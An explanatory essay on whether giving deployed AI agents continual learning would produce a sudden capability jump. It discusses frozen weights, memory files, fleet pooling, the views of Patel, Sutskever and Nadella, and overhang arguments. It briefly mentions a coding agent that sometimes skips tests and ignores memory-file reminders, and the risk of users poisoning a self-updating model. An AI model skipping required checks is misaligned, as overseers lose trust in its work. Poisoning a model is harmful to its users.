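# How large a sudden gain continual learning would bring to AI agents already deployed

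## Why AI agents in use today do not learn from their work

Continual learning is the ability of a system to go on improving from its own experience for as long as it operates. People have it: a bookkeeper in her third year at a firm does the accounts faster and with fewer errors than in her first month, without further schooling. The AI agents that companies sell today have it only in weak forms. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) together with software that lets it act, for instance by searching files, running code or sending messages. An agent can spend hours on a company's code, but the next one the company starts will lack whatever the first one found out unless someone wrote it down. Some observers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect a sudden jump in capability when developers remove that limit. Judging this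 forecast requires knowing what causes the limit.

### Training and use

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. The developer then adjusts them further using worked examples and rewards for good answers. The adjustments stop when the developer releases the model. Its weights are then frozen, meaning that they do not change while the model is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that even telling a model it did a good job does not change its weights.

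Companies guarantee customers that a deployed model's weights will stay fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, promises that the weights and configuration behind a given model name stay the same and that any updated version gets a new name. Only the systems around the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests, may change, and this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

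Developers usually keep an agent's weights fixed after deployment, partly because of cost. Retraining a model after every session is far too expensive, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), and training it briefly on a few recent interactions is cheaper but damages its general abilities. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of constant updates. Such updates would also be a safety risk, because malicious users could easily train a public chatbot to be racist if it adjusted itself after every piece of user feedback, *Transformer* notes.

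### The context window and the fresh start

Information that a model takes in during use goes into its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* each have a window of one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly a dozen novels, based on Transformer's figure of 25 novels for two million tokens.

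A model can adapt considerably within its context window. If it sees three invoices coded the way a firm likes them, it will probably code the fourth correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the window. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that an instruction given only in conversation can be lost at this step, whereas the instruction file in the project's main folder survives because the software rereads it from disk. Larger windows delay the problem, but Anthropic also tells developers that more context is not automatically better.

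An agent loses the contents of its context window when the session ends. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because the software sends the earlier messages with each new one. A developer can have OpenAI keep the history and link each request to the previous one, but the model still processes the whole history each time, and OpenAI bills for it again.

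An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. A provider runs a great many instances at once on the same weights. Any two that begin with the same text are identical at the start, so the thousandth instance to meet a particular problem has no advantage over the first. Instances may still produce different outputs, partly because the software picks among likely next words with some randomness.

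### Where a lasting update can go

Updating the weights is the obvious way to make a lasting change to an agent, but its other parts can also change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* belongs to a 2026 sequence of posts on the online forum LessWrong. The sequence lists five places for updates: the weights, the context window, memory, the software around the model, and the tools.

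Updating a model's weights after release is already an ordinary commercial service. Google lets customers of Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, adjust its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A travel company might do this with its old customer emails so that replies match its house style. But someone at the company has to collect the emails and start the training, and according to Transformer, the method works for small changes but not large ones.

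The context window can hold a lasting update if the software saves its contents. In an everyday case, a researcher pastes last year's paper into the conversation before asking for help with the follow-up. OpenAI also lets developers store a conversation under a permanent identifier and resume it in another session or on another device. The update lasts as long as the history fits in the context window.

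Memory files are notes stored outside the model that the software loads into the context window when a session starts or when the notes become relevant. Claude Code has two kinds. People write the first, a file named CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic suggests adding a line to it when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. The model writes the second kind. For example, if a programmer tells it to use one package installer and never the other, it saves that preference in a notes folder. At the start of each conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that folder's index, whichever is less, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow what it reads. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, in which the hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

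Researchers have turned this kind of note-taking into a loop. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent retrieves a written skill that suits the task, carries it out with the frozen model, and uses the result to revise the skill. The agent behaves differently next time because the text given to the model has changed.

The fourth place is the scaffold or harness, the program that calls the model, fills its context window and executes its commands. If a team notices that its coding agent sometimes skips the tests, it can write a reminder in a memory file, but the agent may ignore it. The team can instead put the lesson into the program by setting up a hook, as the feature is called in Claude Code. A hook is a command that the software runs at a fixed point, such as before the agent saves a finished change, whatever the model decides.

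Tools are what an agent can use to get information or do things. If an office connects its agent to the shared calendar, the agent can book meeting rooms in every later session. An agent can also make its own tools, such as a short script that converts a supplier's spreadsheet, and keep them for next month's delivery.

These categories overlap, since a note in a memory file has no effect until the software puts it into the context window. Academic work has also moved toward learning outside the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that the older literature assumed that learning happens in a training stage before release, that the weights hold whatever the system learns, and that learning proceeds by gradient updates, the small numerical adjustments that make up training. Much recent work on agents drops all three assumptions.

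### What counts as continual learning

The LessWrong sequence first gives a minimal definition of a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Many agents already meet this definition, since a line that Claude Code adds to its own notes is a persistent update. The sequence therefore sets a higher standard for an *effective* continual learner, which must constantly undergo persistent updates while in use, learn useful knowledge and skills efficiently from them, and not seriously forget what it could already do.

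A model can do much better on a question by producing ten answers and picking the best, or by reasoning for an hour before replying. This does not meet the requirement that updates last, though it is easily mistaken for learning. Hou and colleagues separate it from learning because it usually leaves the system unchanged once the question is answered.

The widest gap between agents and people is in efficiency, according to the sequence. A human researcher can take a general lesson from one failed project and apply it for years. Agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any individual, yet the sequence notes that nothing so far has made them as good at conducting research from start to finish as capable people become with years of practice. Having a person read the transcripts and write down the lessons also reduces efficiency, because human attention is slow and scarce.

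The authors treat continual learning as a matter of degree because an agent can meet each of the three conditions to a greater or lesser extent. An agent may update after every experience or after one in a thousand. A lesson only has to last as long as it is useful. An agent whose context window could hold several months of work would therefore be learning continually even if the window were later cleared, though to a lesser degree than an agent whose weights had changed permanently. The authors add that major advances in AI may not need a breakthrough in continual learning.

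People disagree about how much an agent can learn without changes to its weights. The sequence argues that some learning will need weight updates, because models cope badly with a lot of interrelated material in the context window. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted by Transformer, expects that scaling up present systems alone will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights gained lasting ability from an external memory, which is some evidence that notes alone can help. But according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, the published gains for self-improving agents came from benchmarks that stay within one domain and do not shift over time, which is easier than a job where new kinds of task keep arriving.

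The condition about forgetting exists because of catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago. It happens because the same weights serve many skills, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can ruin others. In the formal statement by Hou and colleagues, tasks arrive one after another, and at step *k* the learner should keep the sum of its expected errors on tasks 1 to *k* low, although it no longer has full access to the data for the earlier ones. Training on task *k* alone reduces the last term of that sum but does nothing to keep the others low. The usual remedy is to include some of the old data in the training. It is less clear how bad the problem is in today's large models. The survey cites tests by Luo and colleagues in which domain knowledge, reasoning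 and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) went on, and declined more in the larger models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, argues that size and broad initial training make models forget less, and that much of the apparently lost knowledge remains in the network and is fairly easy to recover. Luo's models had between one and seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the essay may well be right about the models companies now sell. Its author concedes, though, that scale has reduced the interference but not removed it.

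Keeping the weights frozen avoids this problem, but revising an agent's notes can cause a similar one. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies coding agents that rewrite a stored skill after feedback. Because a revision that helps with one family of tasks can hurt performance on another, the paper measures performance on other families as well as the current one after each rewrite.

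### One instance or the whole fleet

A provider's fleet is all the instances of its models running at a given time. By default, what one instance learns does not reach the others. Suppose an agent working for a bakery discovers that a tax office's website rejects dates in a certain format and records this in its notes. An agent running the same model for a florist will still hit the same error later.

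Which agents can use a lesson depends on where the agent or its users store it. According to Anthropic, the notes the model writes for itself in Claude Code stay on one machine, while a project's CLAUDE.md file is shared with the whole team along with the code. A company can also install a central file on all its employees' computers. None of these methods passes lessons to another company's agents.

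By contrast, when a provider trains an ability into the weights of a new model version, every instance of that version has the ability from its first request. Customers do have to move to the new version, and software that calls the old one by name keeps using the old weights until someone changes the name.

Pooling means combining what many instances learned into something all of them can use. Even if each agent has a good memory, someone or some automatic process has to gather the lessons, work out which ones hold outside the place they came from, and then either train them into the weights or put them in a memory that every instance consults. The provider also needs permission. OpenAI tells developers that it does not train its models on data sent through its API, the channel through which other companies' software uses the models, without their explicit consent. *How might continual learning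 affect safety and alignment?* nonetheless expects agents that learn on the job to share a memory bank or even weight updates, because passing everything from one agent's context window to another's is inefficient. It gives Claude Code as an early example, where several agents working on parts of one task can read the same CLAUDE.md file.

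## The argument that every deployed agent would gain at once

Every instance of a new AI model version has its improvements from the start, whereas a hospital that buys a new kind of infusion pump has to train its nurses one by one, and the last may learn to use it months after the first. People who expect a sudden jump in capability argue that if a provider worked out how to make agents learn on the job, it could give that ability at once to a large number of agents that already have work to do. They see today's agents as an overhang, a stock of something useful that has built up unused and that people can quickly put to work once a missing part arrives.

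The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many instances of the same models are already running. *This is a fact.*
2. They all lack one important ability, which is to learn from their work in a way that lasts. *This is partly a fact, because weak forms of the ability exist. Whether its absence is what mainly holds agents back is a matter of opinion.*
3. A provider can deliver the ability to all of them as an update. *This is a prediction, though providers already deliver other improvements this way.*
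4. The copies can combine what they learn. *This is also a prediction.*
5. Therefore the total capability of deployed agents jumps. *This is the conclusion, and it is a prediction too.*

### How well the premises hold up

Coding agents already keep notes, so an update would improve something they do badly rather than add a new ability. How much this would help depends on how far poor learning holds them back, and heavy users of the models disagree about that.

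Patel (2025) formed his opinion after spending probably more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast. He wanted models to clean up transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help him write essays, and he rated their work at five out of ten. The models could pick up his style within a session but lost it by the next one. He still paid a person to rewrite the transcripts, although a model could technically do it, because a person learns what he likes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving the next student written notes. Even with very good notes, no student would play well on the first try.

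Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher replying under the essay, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought something else limits AIs at most useful tasks. In software engineering, he wrote, they could not match a person given three hours, typically because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. Later events partly support him. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that language models had taken over software engineering, even though they still could not learn in the strict sense. But software may be a special case, because so much of it is text that written notes help a lot. Patel expects notes to work less well in other fields.

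The premise about delivery goes well beyond what providers do today, because an agent that learns would keep changing after the update. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* separates simpler forms of learning, such as saved memories and revised instructions that a person approves, from regular changes to a deployed model's weights. Companies can inspect and undo the simpler forms, and many will adopt them without calling them continual learning. Before they let a model change its own weights, they need to know whether their data stays private, whether someone could poison the model with bad data, and how to return to an earlier version. Gradient Flow therefore does not expect continual learning to become mainstream all at once.

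Some companies already retrain models on feedback from their own work, but each does it separately, and one company's improvements don't help agents at other companies. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose customers connect its platform to their work applications. The platform then retrains an open-source model on what it collects there. The companies Harvey and Rogo use it to teach their systems the finer points of contract analysis and business valuation.

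Researchers also disagree about when providers will have continual learning ready to deliver to everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, is more cautious. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was facing, and take in new information without overwriting the old. Nobody had demonstrated this. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint, predicts that companies will eventually ship models that update themselves and suggests that safety concerns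 may be holding them back.

The premise that copies can combine what they learn is easy to satisfy for text and hard for weights. A company can copy a file of lessons to all its agents in seconds. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel conceded that merging the weight changes made by many customers' agents may be technically harder than updating one customer's weights, though he expects developers to solve this in time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he reports a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines agents that go out to do specialised jobs and then bring what they learned back to a central model, which trains on all of it in batches.

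Much of what agents learn at work may also be of little use elsewhere. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so a developer would need to train a model separately for each laboratory and then again for the next small task. Patel uses the example to show why agents must learn on the job. It supports that point, but it counts against the premise about pooling, because an agent would gain little from what another had learned in a different laboratory.

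### What Patel expected in June 2025

In his June 2025 essay, Patel mostly argues against excitement about the near future. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that cannot build up context cannot work as real employees. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

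Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once developers solved continual learning. A discontinuity is a rise far above the earlier trend. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, but Patel gave no such figure. He reasoned that AIs would do different jobs throughout the economy and learn from them as people do. Unlike people, the copies could combine what they learned, so in effect one AI would be learning every job in the world. He thought this AI might become a superintelligence quite quickly, without better algorithms, and called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

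In the same essay, he wrote that he did not expect a company to announce one day that it had completely solved continual learning. Because companies have reasons to release innovations quickly, he expected the public to see a broken early version long before a system that truly learns like a person, and so to have plenty of notice. This is hard to reconcile with every agent gaining at once. If the ability comes in several imperfect versions, each update brings only part of the gain, and the discontinuity is between the years before those versions and the years after them.

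Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he expected human-like learning much sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028. He did not expect it to arrive in one step either. In the scenario, a company adds a round of training every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. It has a clumsy solution in early 2027 and better ones around the middle of that year. Its engineers would see gradual progress, but the change could look sudden to a customer who renews a contract once a year.

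Greenblatt accepted that it was reasonable to expect rapid superintelligence from such a learner, but thought it might come more slowly than Patel suggested if the learning took a great deal of computation. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected developers soon to use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many, for a single training run. If an AI learned as much from each experience as a person does, with no more computation than the brain uses, a developer could give it thousands of lifetimes of learning almost immediately, and it would be vastly superhuman. He concluded that AIs will either learn less from each experience than people do or need more computation to learn as much.

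### Ability, value and lead

Three things can change separately: what each agent can do, what the work of the whole fleet is worth, and how far one provider gets ahead of the others. People who discuss the jump often conflate them.

An update that lets agents learn may not make them any better at their work on the day it arrives. If an insurance company's agent receives the update on Monday morning, it will know no more about the company's claims that afternoon than it did before, and it will make fewer mistakes only after it has handled some claims. The same would be true if a million agents received the update at once.

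The value of the fleet's work can rise by much more than the agents' ability. With Patel's transcripts, for example, the model could already do most of the job, and remembering his preferences might have been enough for him to stop paying a person. If many customers are in that position, a modest improvement could shift a large amount of work from people to agents. Patel's phrase about a discontinuity referred to value.

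But customers have to hand over the work, which may take them a long time. Patel expects them to be quick if the agents are good enough. An agent with human-like learning could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the agents that already work there. Hiring a person is also risky because an employer cannot easily tell beforehand who is good, whereas a company that has found one good agent can start more copies of it. Patel made these points about AI that can do a knowledge worker's job, so they are weak evidence of how customers would treat the broken early version he expects to come first.

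A sudden gain gives a provider a lead only if its rivals cannot match it. If all the large providers released learning agents within a few months of each other, their deployed agents could become far more valuable without any provider gaining a lead. A provider could also build a long lead over several years from its agents' accumulated experience, without a jump at any one release.

### Sutskever and Nadella

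Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the argument in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) had misled people into imagining a finished system that can do everything, whereas humans have a foundation of skills and learn the rest. He pictured a superintelligence as an extremely able 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor, so deploying it would include a period of trial and error.

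Patel then described copies that learn every job at the same time and merge what they know, and asked whether Sutskever expected this to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible because there would be strong pressure to use such efficient workers, but that the world is large and parts of it move at different speeds. He would not say how rapid the growth might be. He also expected any release to be gradual, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

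Patel asked why the first company with such a system would not take all the gains. Sutskever replied that when one company had made an advance in the past, others had scrambled to produce something similar and prices had fallen. He expected companies to specialise, perhaps with one excelling at litigation, because each would have put a great deal of computation and experience into its field and the others would not want to repeat that work. Patel objected that a single company could assign an instance to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that it would not happen. He did not say which premise was wrong, so his answer rests mainly on past competition.

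Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, faced the same question that month in Patel's *How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Patel argued that continual learning would be enormously valuable to whichever model company was ahead, and asked what would happen to Microsoft if that was another company. Nadella agreed that it would be "game set match" if only one model was widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously. He denied that this was happening, and said that programmers were using several models and fewer of them relied on just one. He compared models to databases, where people once asked whether one product would serve every purpose and ended up with many. He expected models that see a lot of data to gain some advantage, but not in every field, region and type of customer at once.

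One reason to treat Nadella's forecast with some caution is that Microsoft sells access to models from several developers, so it benefits if there are many of them. His observation about coding was correct, but it described a market in which no model could learn from use. It also concerns only who gets ahead. If three providers each have a third of the market and all release learning agents, every customer's agents could still improve at about the same time. Sutskever's point about competition doesn't rule this out either.

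### How Patel's view changed

A few weeks after interviewing Nadella, Patel moved close to Nadella's position. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, published on 2 December 2025, he wrote that he did not expect runaway gains for the first model to solve continual learning. He now thought it would develop gradually, as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, yet developers were still improving it years later. He predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026 and that human-level learning could take another 5 to 10 years.

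In the meantime, rivals could try out the first version, work out how it was done and build a slightly better one. Patel also expected diminishing returns as more agents learned from the same kind of work. He pointed out that companies had hoped for self-reinforcing advantages before, for instance from having many chat users, but these had done little to reduce competition. Nadella had used the phrase about game, set and match for a single dominant model, while Patel repeated it for the case where a complete solution appeared out of nowhere.

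He still held to the larger prediction. The same essay forecasts that within a decade or two there will be billions of human-like intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn. But he no longer expected one company to keep the benefits.

In August 2026 Patel gave a different answer to the question of the lead. He predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. People would give the best model more work and harder work, their feedback would improve it, and the improvement would attract more work. Companies would therefore feel pressure to release their best models earlier. He noted that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally from February but released it to the public only in June, and that with continual learning this delay would have meant giving up four months of experience.

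He also expected customers to find it harder to switch providers. A programmer can now start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. If the agent has spent months learning about an organisation, replacing it is more like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. Customers will try to avoid this dependence, he wrote, but providers may offer lower prices to those who let the model train on their sessions, or withhold their best models from those who do not.

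Patel's December and August views are partly compatible. In December he said that rivals would copy the method of learning. In August he was talking about what a model has learned by using that method, which a rival cannot get by studying the product. A provider could lose its technical lead within months and still keep its customers for years because its agents have learned how those customers' businesses work, which would give it a strong position but hardly a runaway lead.

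Patel's December and August views do conflict on whether serving more customers keeps making a model better. If the returns diminish as quickly as he suggested in December, several large providers would soon have all the experience they need in most fields, and being ahead would be worth less over time. His August prediction requires extra use to keep producing useful lessons. He did not say in August why his earlier objection no longer applied. He did expect AIs to grow more different as they had different experiences, which suggests he thinks each AI will keep much of what it learns to itself.

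By November 2026 Patel was arguing for fast progress on other grounds. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he defended his essay forecasting superintelligence by 2030 through AI systems that help build better AI systems. He still maintained that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In December 2025 he had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI.

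Patel's new route to superintelligence does not require deployed agents to learn from their work, but it could make that learning arrive more suddenly. Kokotajlo had argued in reply to the June 2025 essay that once AIs speed up research, an innovation that seems likely to come in 2032 could come in the same year as the speed-up. Customers would then have much less warning than Patel originally expected, and a developer might have a good version of continual learning before most customers had used a bad one.

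## What the comparison with an overhang assumes

The comparison comes from an older argument about computers. Some writers expected human-level AI within decades because computers were getting cheaper so fast. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) that if cheap computers arrived on time but the software came late, there would be enough computing power to run a great many copies of the first human-level AI at once. People who expect a jump from continual learning make a similar claim about agents. But the chips that run deployed agents are already busy, so a sudden gain would have to come from something other than unused computing power.

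### Computers waiting for software

Sandberg summarised the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He and Shulman were answering the argument that processors as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, for example, 2040, that cheap processors will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and that human-level AI will then cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Sandberg and Shulman doubted that software would follow hardware so reliably. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. New algorithms depended on rare insights. Sandberg thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 working for ten.

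If computers are the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left over for extra copies, and the number of copies will grow only as fast as they can add hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough to run human-level AI. When someone writes the program, developers will be able to run many copies immediately, or faster and larger versions.

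The length of the wait determines the size of the jump. Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. If the software arrives just when the budget can pay for one copy, the developer has one copy that day and two copies two years later. If it arrives 20 years after that point, computing power per dollar has doubled ten times, and the same budget pays for 1,024 copies on the first day. In general, a delay of *D* years gives 2^(*D*/2) copies on the first day. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would start fairly gently and a late one would be very sharp.

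Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea of an overhang in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites the chapter, defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. On this definition, the computers may already be in use, but with less efficient programs. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes the result as a population of AIs that quickly outnumbers people and may think thousands or millions of times faster. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while computers are still expensive, so the first powerful AI costs a lot to run and is therefore rare.

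Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added another stock, the text people have already written. A human-level AI that read very fast could learn a lot from the internet as soon as it had access. Members of an online reading group criticised this idea in their discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*. One asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet earlier, as a weaker system learning to read. Developers would also have bought more hardware earlier if it was cheap and useful.

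Another member suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources at all, so the ability to use them would come in one step. The same member admitted that this step would then need an explanation other than the overhang. A third member pointed out that any such gain could happen only once.

The objection about reading proved right for language models. Developers trained them on nearly the whole public internet long before any AI could do every job a person can. The same objection applies to continual learning, because developers have strong reasons to use whatever today's agents can already learn from.

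### Other stocks: money, research and unused features

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones applied the word to the money companies could spend on AI. He defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time without realising it. He wrote shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, which he estimated cost about $5 million in computing power and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Any of them could therefore afford a model a hundred times larger, for about $1 billion, and he thought such projects might be only months away.

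Jones then considered what could stop a company from spending the money. Models might stop improving as they grew. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase could use up the supply. Running costs worried him less, because even a model a thousand times larger would cost only about $2 per page of output.

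One commenter on the post explained that Google's two AI laboratories had not built such models because their leaders did not believe size was enough. A reply two years later said both had moved enormously towards scaling. The unspent money existed, but spending it took longer than Jones feared because people first had to change their minds about scaling.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, identifies the stock as research. Its author thinks published papers may already contain the ingredients of continual learning through weight changes, although nobody has tested them in a model of commercial size. The post highlights two designs from the same group at Google.

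The first, Titans, adds a memory network to a language model. When the model processes unexpected text, it slightly changes the memory network's weights so that it can retrieve the information later. The second, Hope, updates some parts of the model often and others rarely, so that the fast parts pick up new information and the slow ones retain it. In one experiment, models learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost Manchu when they learned Kalamang, but those with three levels of memory did nearly as well as models that had learned only one language. The largest experiments with these designs used models with between 760 million and 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about much larger commercial models.

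One commenter under the post thought the main ingredient was still missing, because developers train models on books, documents and artificially joined texts, none of which show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and improving. If that is right, larger versions of Titans or Hope would not be enough. Even if the ingredients are ready, this kind of overhang concerns timing: continual learning could arrive earlier than most people expect, but deployed agents would not necessarily gain more from it.

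OpenAI's phrase "capability overhang" is about how people use AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on the same ChatGPT plan by how much reasoning text the model produced for them. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber, and OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much on average. Among active users of the paid version for large companies, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search.

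Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applied the term "overhang" to governments and economies. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, noted that some countries used three times as much AI reasoning per person as others.

OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is imperfect because it does not capture the most the tools can do. It compares some users with others, and a person who uses seven times as much reasoning does not necessarily get seven times the value. OpenAI also sells the product it thinks people should use more. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought talk of a gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked a product with clear demand.

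OpenAI had delivered data analysis, reasoning and search to all these customers, and many never tried them. A provider could likewise switch on continual learning for everyone and find that customers gave their agents nothing new to do. Continual learning might be easier to adopt than those features, though, because users would not have to learn a new way of working. For example, if an agent remembered how a firm formats its reports, its users would not have to explain it again.

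### Whether a fleet meets the conditions

Shulman and Sandberg's case produces a sudden jump only under five conditions:

1. A stock has built up.
2. The stock is idle or poorly used.
3. Only one part is missing.
4. That part works with the stock as it stands.
5. Nothing else becomes the limit when the part arrives.

A fleet is a large stock, but it is already in use. If a provider has a million instances running on Monday and switches on continual learning on Tuesday, it will still have about a million instances. In the original case, by contrast, the number of human-level AIs rose from none to a thousand or more in a day.

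*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, makes a similar point about software in general. A company that writes a better audio player can copy it to every computer at almost no cost, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts could not see how it would cause one.

The size of the fleet therefore does not affect the proportional gain, as long as each agent benefits separately. If an update makes every instance 20% more productive, total output rises by 20% whether there are ten instances or a million. The larger fleet gains much more output in absolute terms, but its percentage gain would be greater only if its agents also learned from one another.

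The unused resources are the information and connections around the agents. Companies have years of emails, customer complaints and transcripts of earlier agent sessions, most of which developers never had for training. This makes private records a better candidate for an overhang than Bostrom's example of the internet. On the first day, a learning agent could start on any records its customer had kept and allowed it to read, but it could not recover sessions that nobody saved. How much an agent can learn from records of work, compared with doing the work, is a separate question.

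Agents already make some use of these records, through software that finds relevant passages in old documents and through summaries that replace the earlier part of a long session. Both methods lose information. For example, an insurer's agent might find the rule on water damage in the manual but miss the pattern in 500 earlier claims. Agents therefore use the records poorly, and the possible gain depends on how much these methods miss.

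Deployed agents also have access to firms' systems. A hotel chain that lets an agent read bookings and issue refunds has already connected its software and decided what the agent may do. If the provider improves that agent, the improved version can issue refunds on its first day, while a new supplier might wait months for the same permissions. The present agent already uses this access, so the access adds nothing by itself, but it lets a better agent start work sooner. The chain might still restrict an agent that changes as it learns, because the staff who approved it had tested a fixed version.

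A provider can also use its delivery channel on the first day, but the channel is not a stock because it does not build up while unused. It affects how fast a gain reaches customers, but not how large the gain is.

The claim that learning is the only missing part is less certain. Greenblatt thought that confusion and poor execution held agents back more than a lack of learning did. The LessWrong post on a continual learning overhang also forecasts a shorter path to general AI only if no other major obstacle appears. Agents' notes have probably already provided some of the benefit.

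Whether continual learning would work with agents already deployed depends on its form. Many improvements need little new training, according to Tom Davidson, a researcher who spoke about the pace of AI progress at Anthropic in September 2023. Developers often fine-tune a model with less than 1% of the computing power used to train it, and changes to prompts or the surrounding software often need no training at all. Research Davidson had worked on found that a single improvement of this kind could often raise performance in a particular area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A provider could add better note-taking to its current agents this way.

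Separate weights for each customer would be much harder to deliver. Providers keep costs down by processing many users' requests in batches on the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that they would lose much of that saving if every customer's agent had its own weights. Updating weights during use also takes extra computing. The paper therefore predicts that the first applications will be updates that a provider computes separately and shares among many users. Customers would probably experience these much like current model releases, only more often.

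Computing power could become the limit even if everything else worked. If a learning agent took twice as much computing as an ordinary one, the same chips would run half as many. Providers might then sell learning agents first to the customers who would pay most, which resembles the alternative that AI Impacts described, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and rare. Heavier use could also run into this limit. OpenAI equates seven times as much reasoning with seven times as much computing power, so a typical subscriber who started using ChatGPT like a heavy user would need seven times the computing.

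Waiting for people can also limit the gain. Davidson considered a future in which AI provides an enormous amount of research labour, and noted that economists expect other things to hold progress back, including the need for humans to approve decisions about safety, ethics or law. He thought nobody could say with confidence how large this effect would be, because one input had rarely risen so suddenly while the others stayed the same. On a smaller scale, an office whose agents learned to prepare contracts faster would still be held back if one lawyer had to sign each one.

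### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. If a program's score on a test has risen by two points a year and a new version raises it by 12 points at once, the discontinuity is six years. In computer chess, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The result depends on which earlier trend the researcher extends, and AI Impacts says it uses judgment to choose one.

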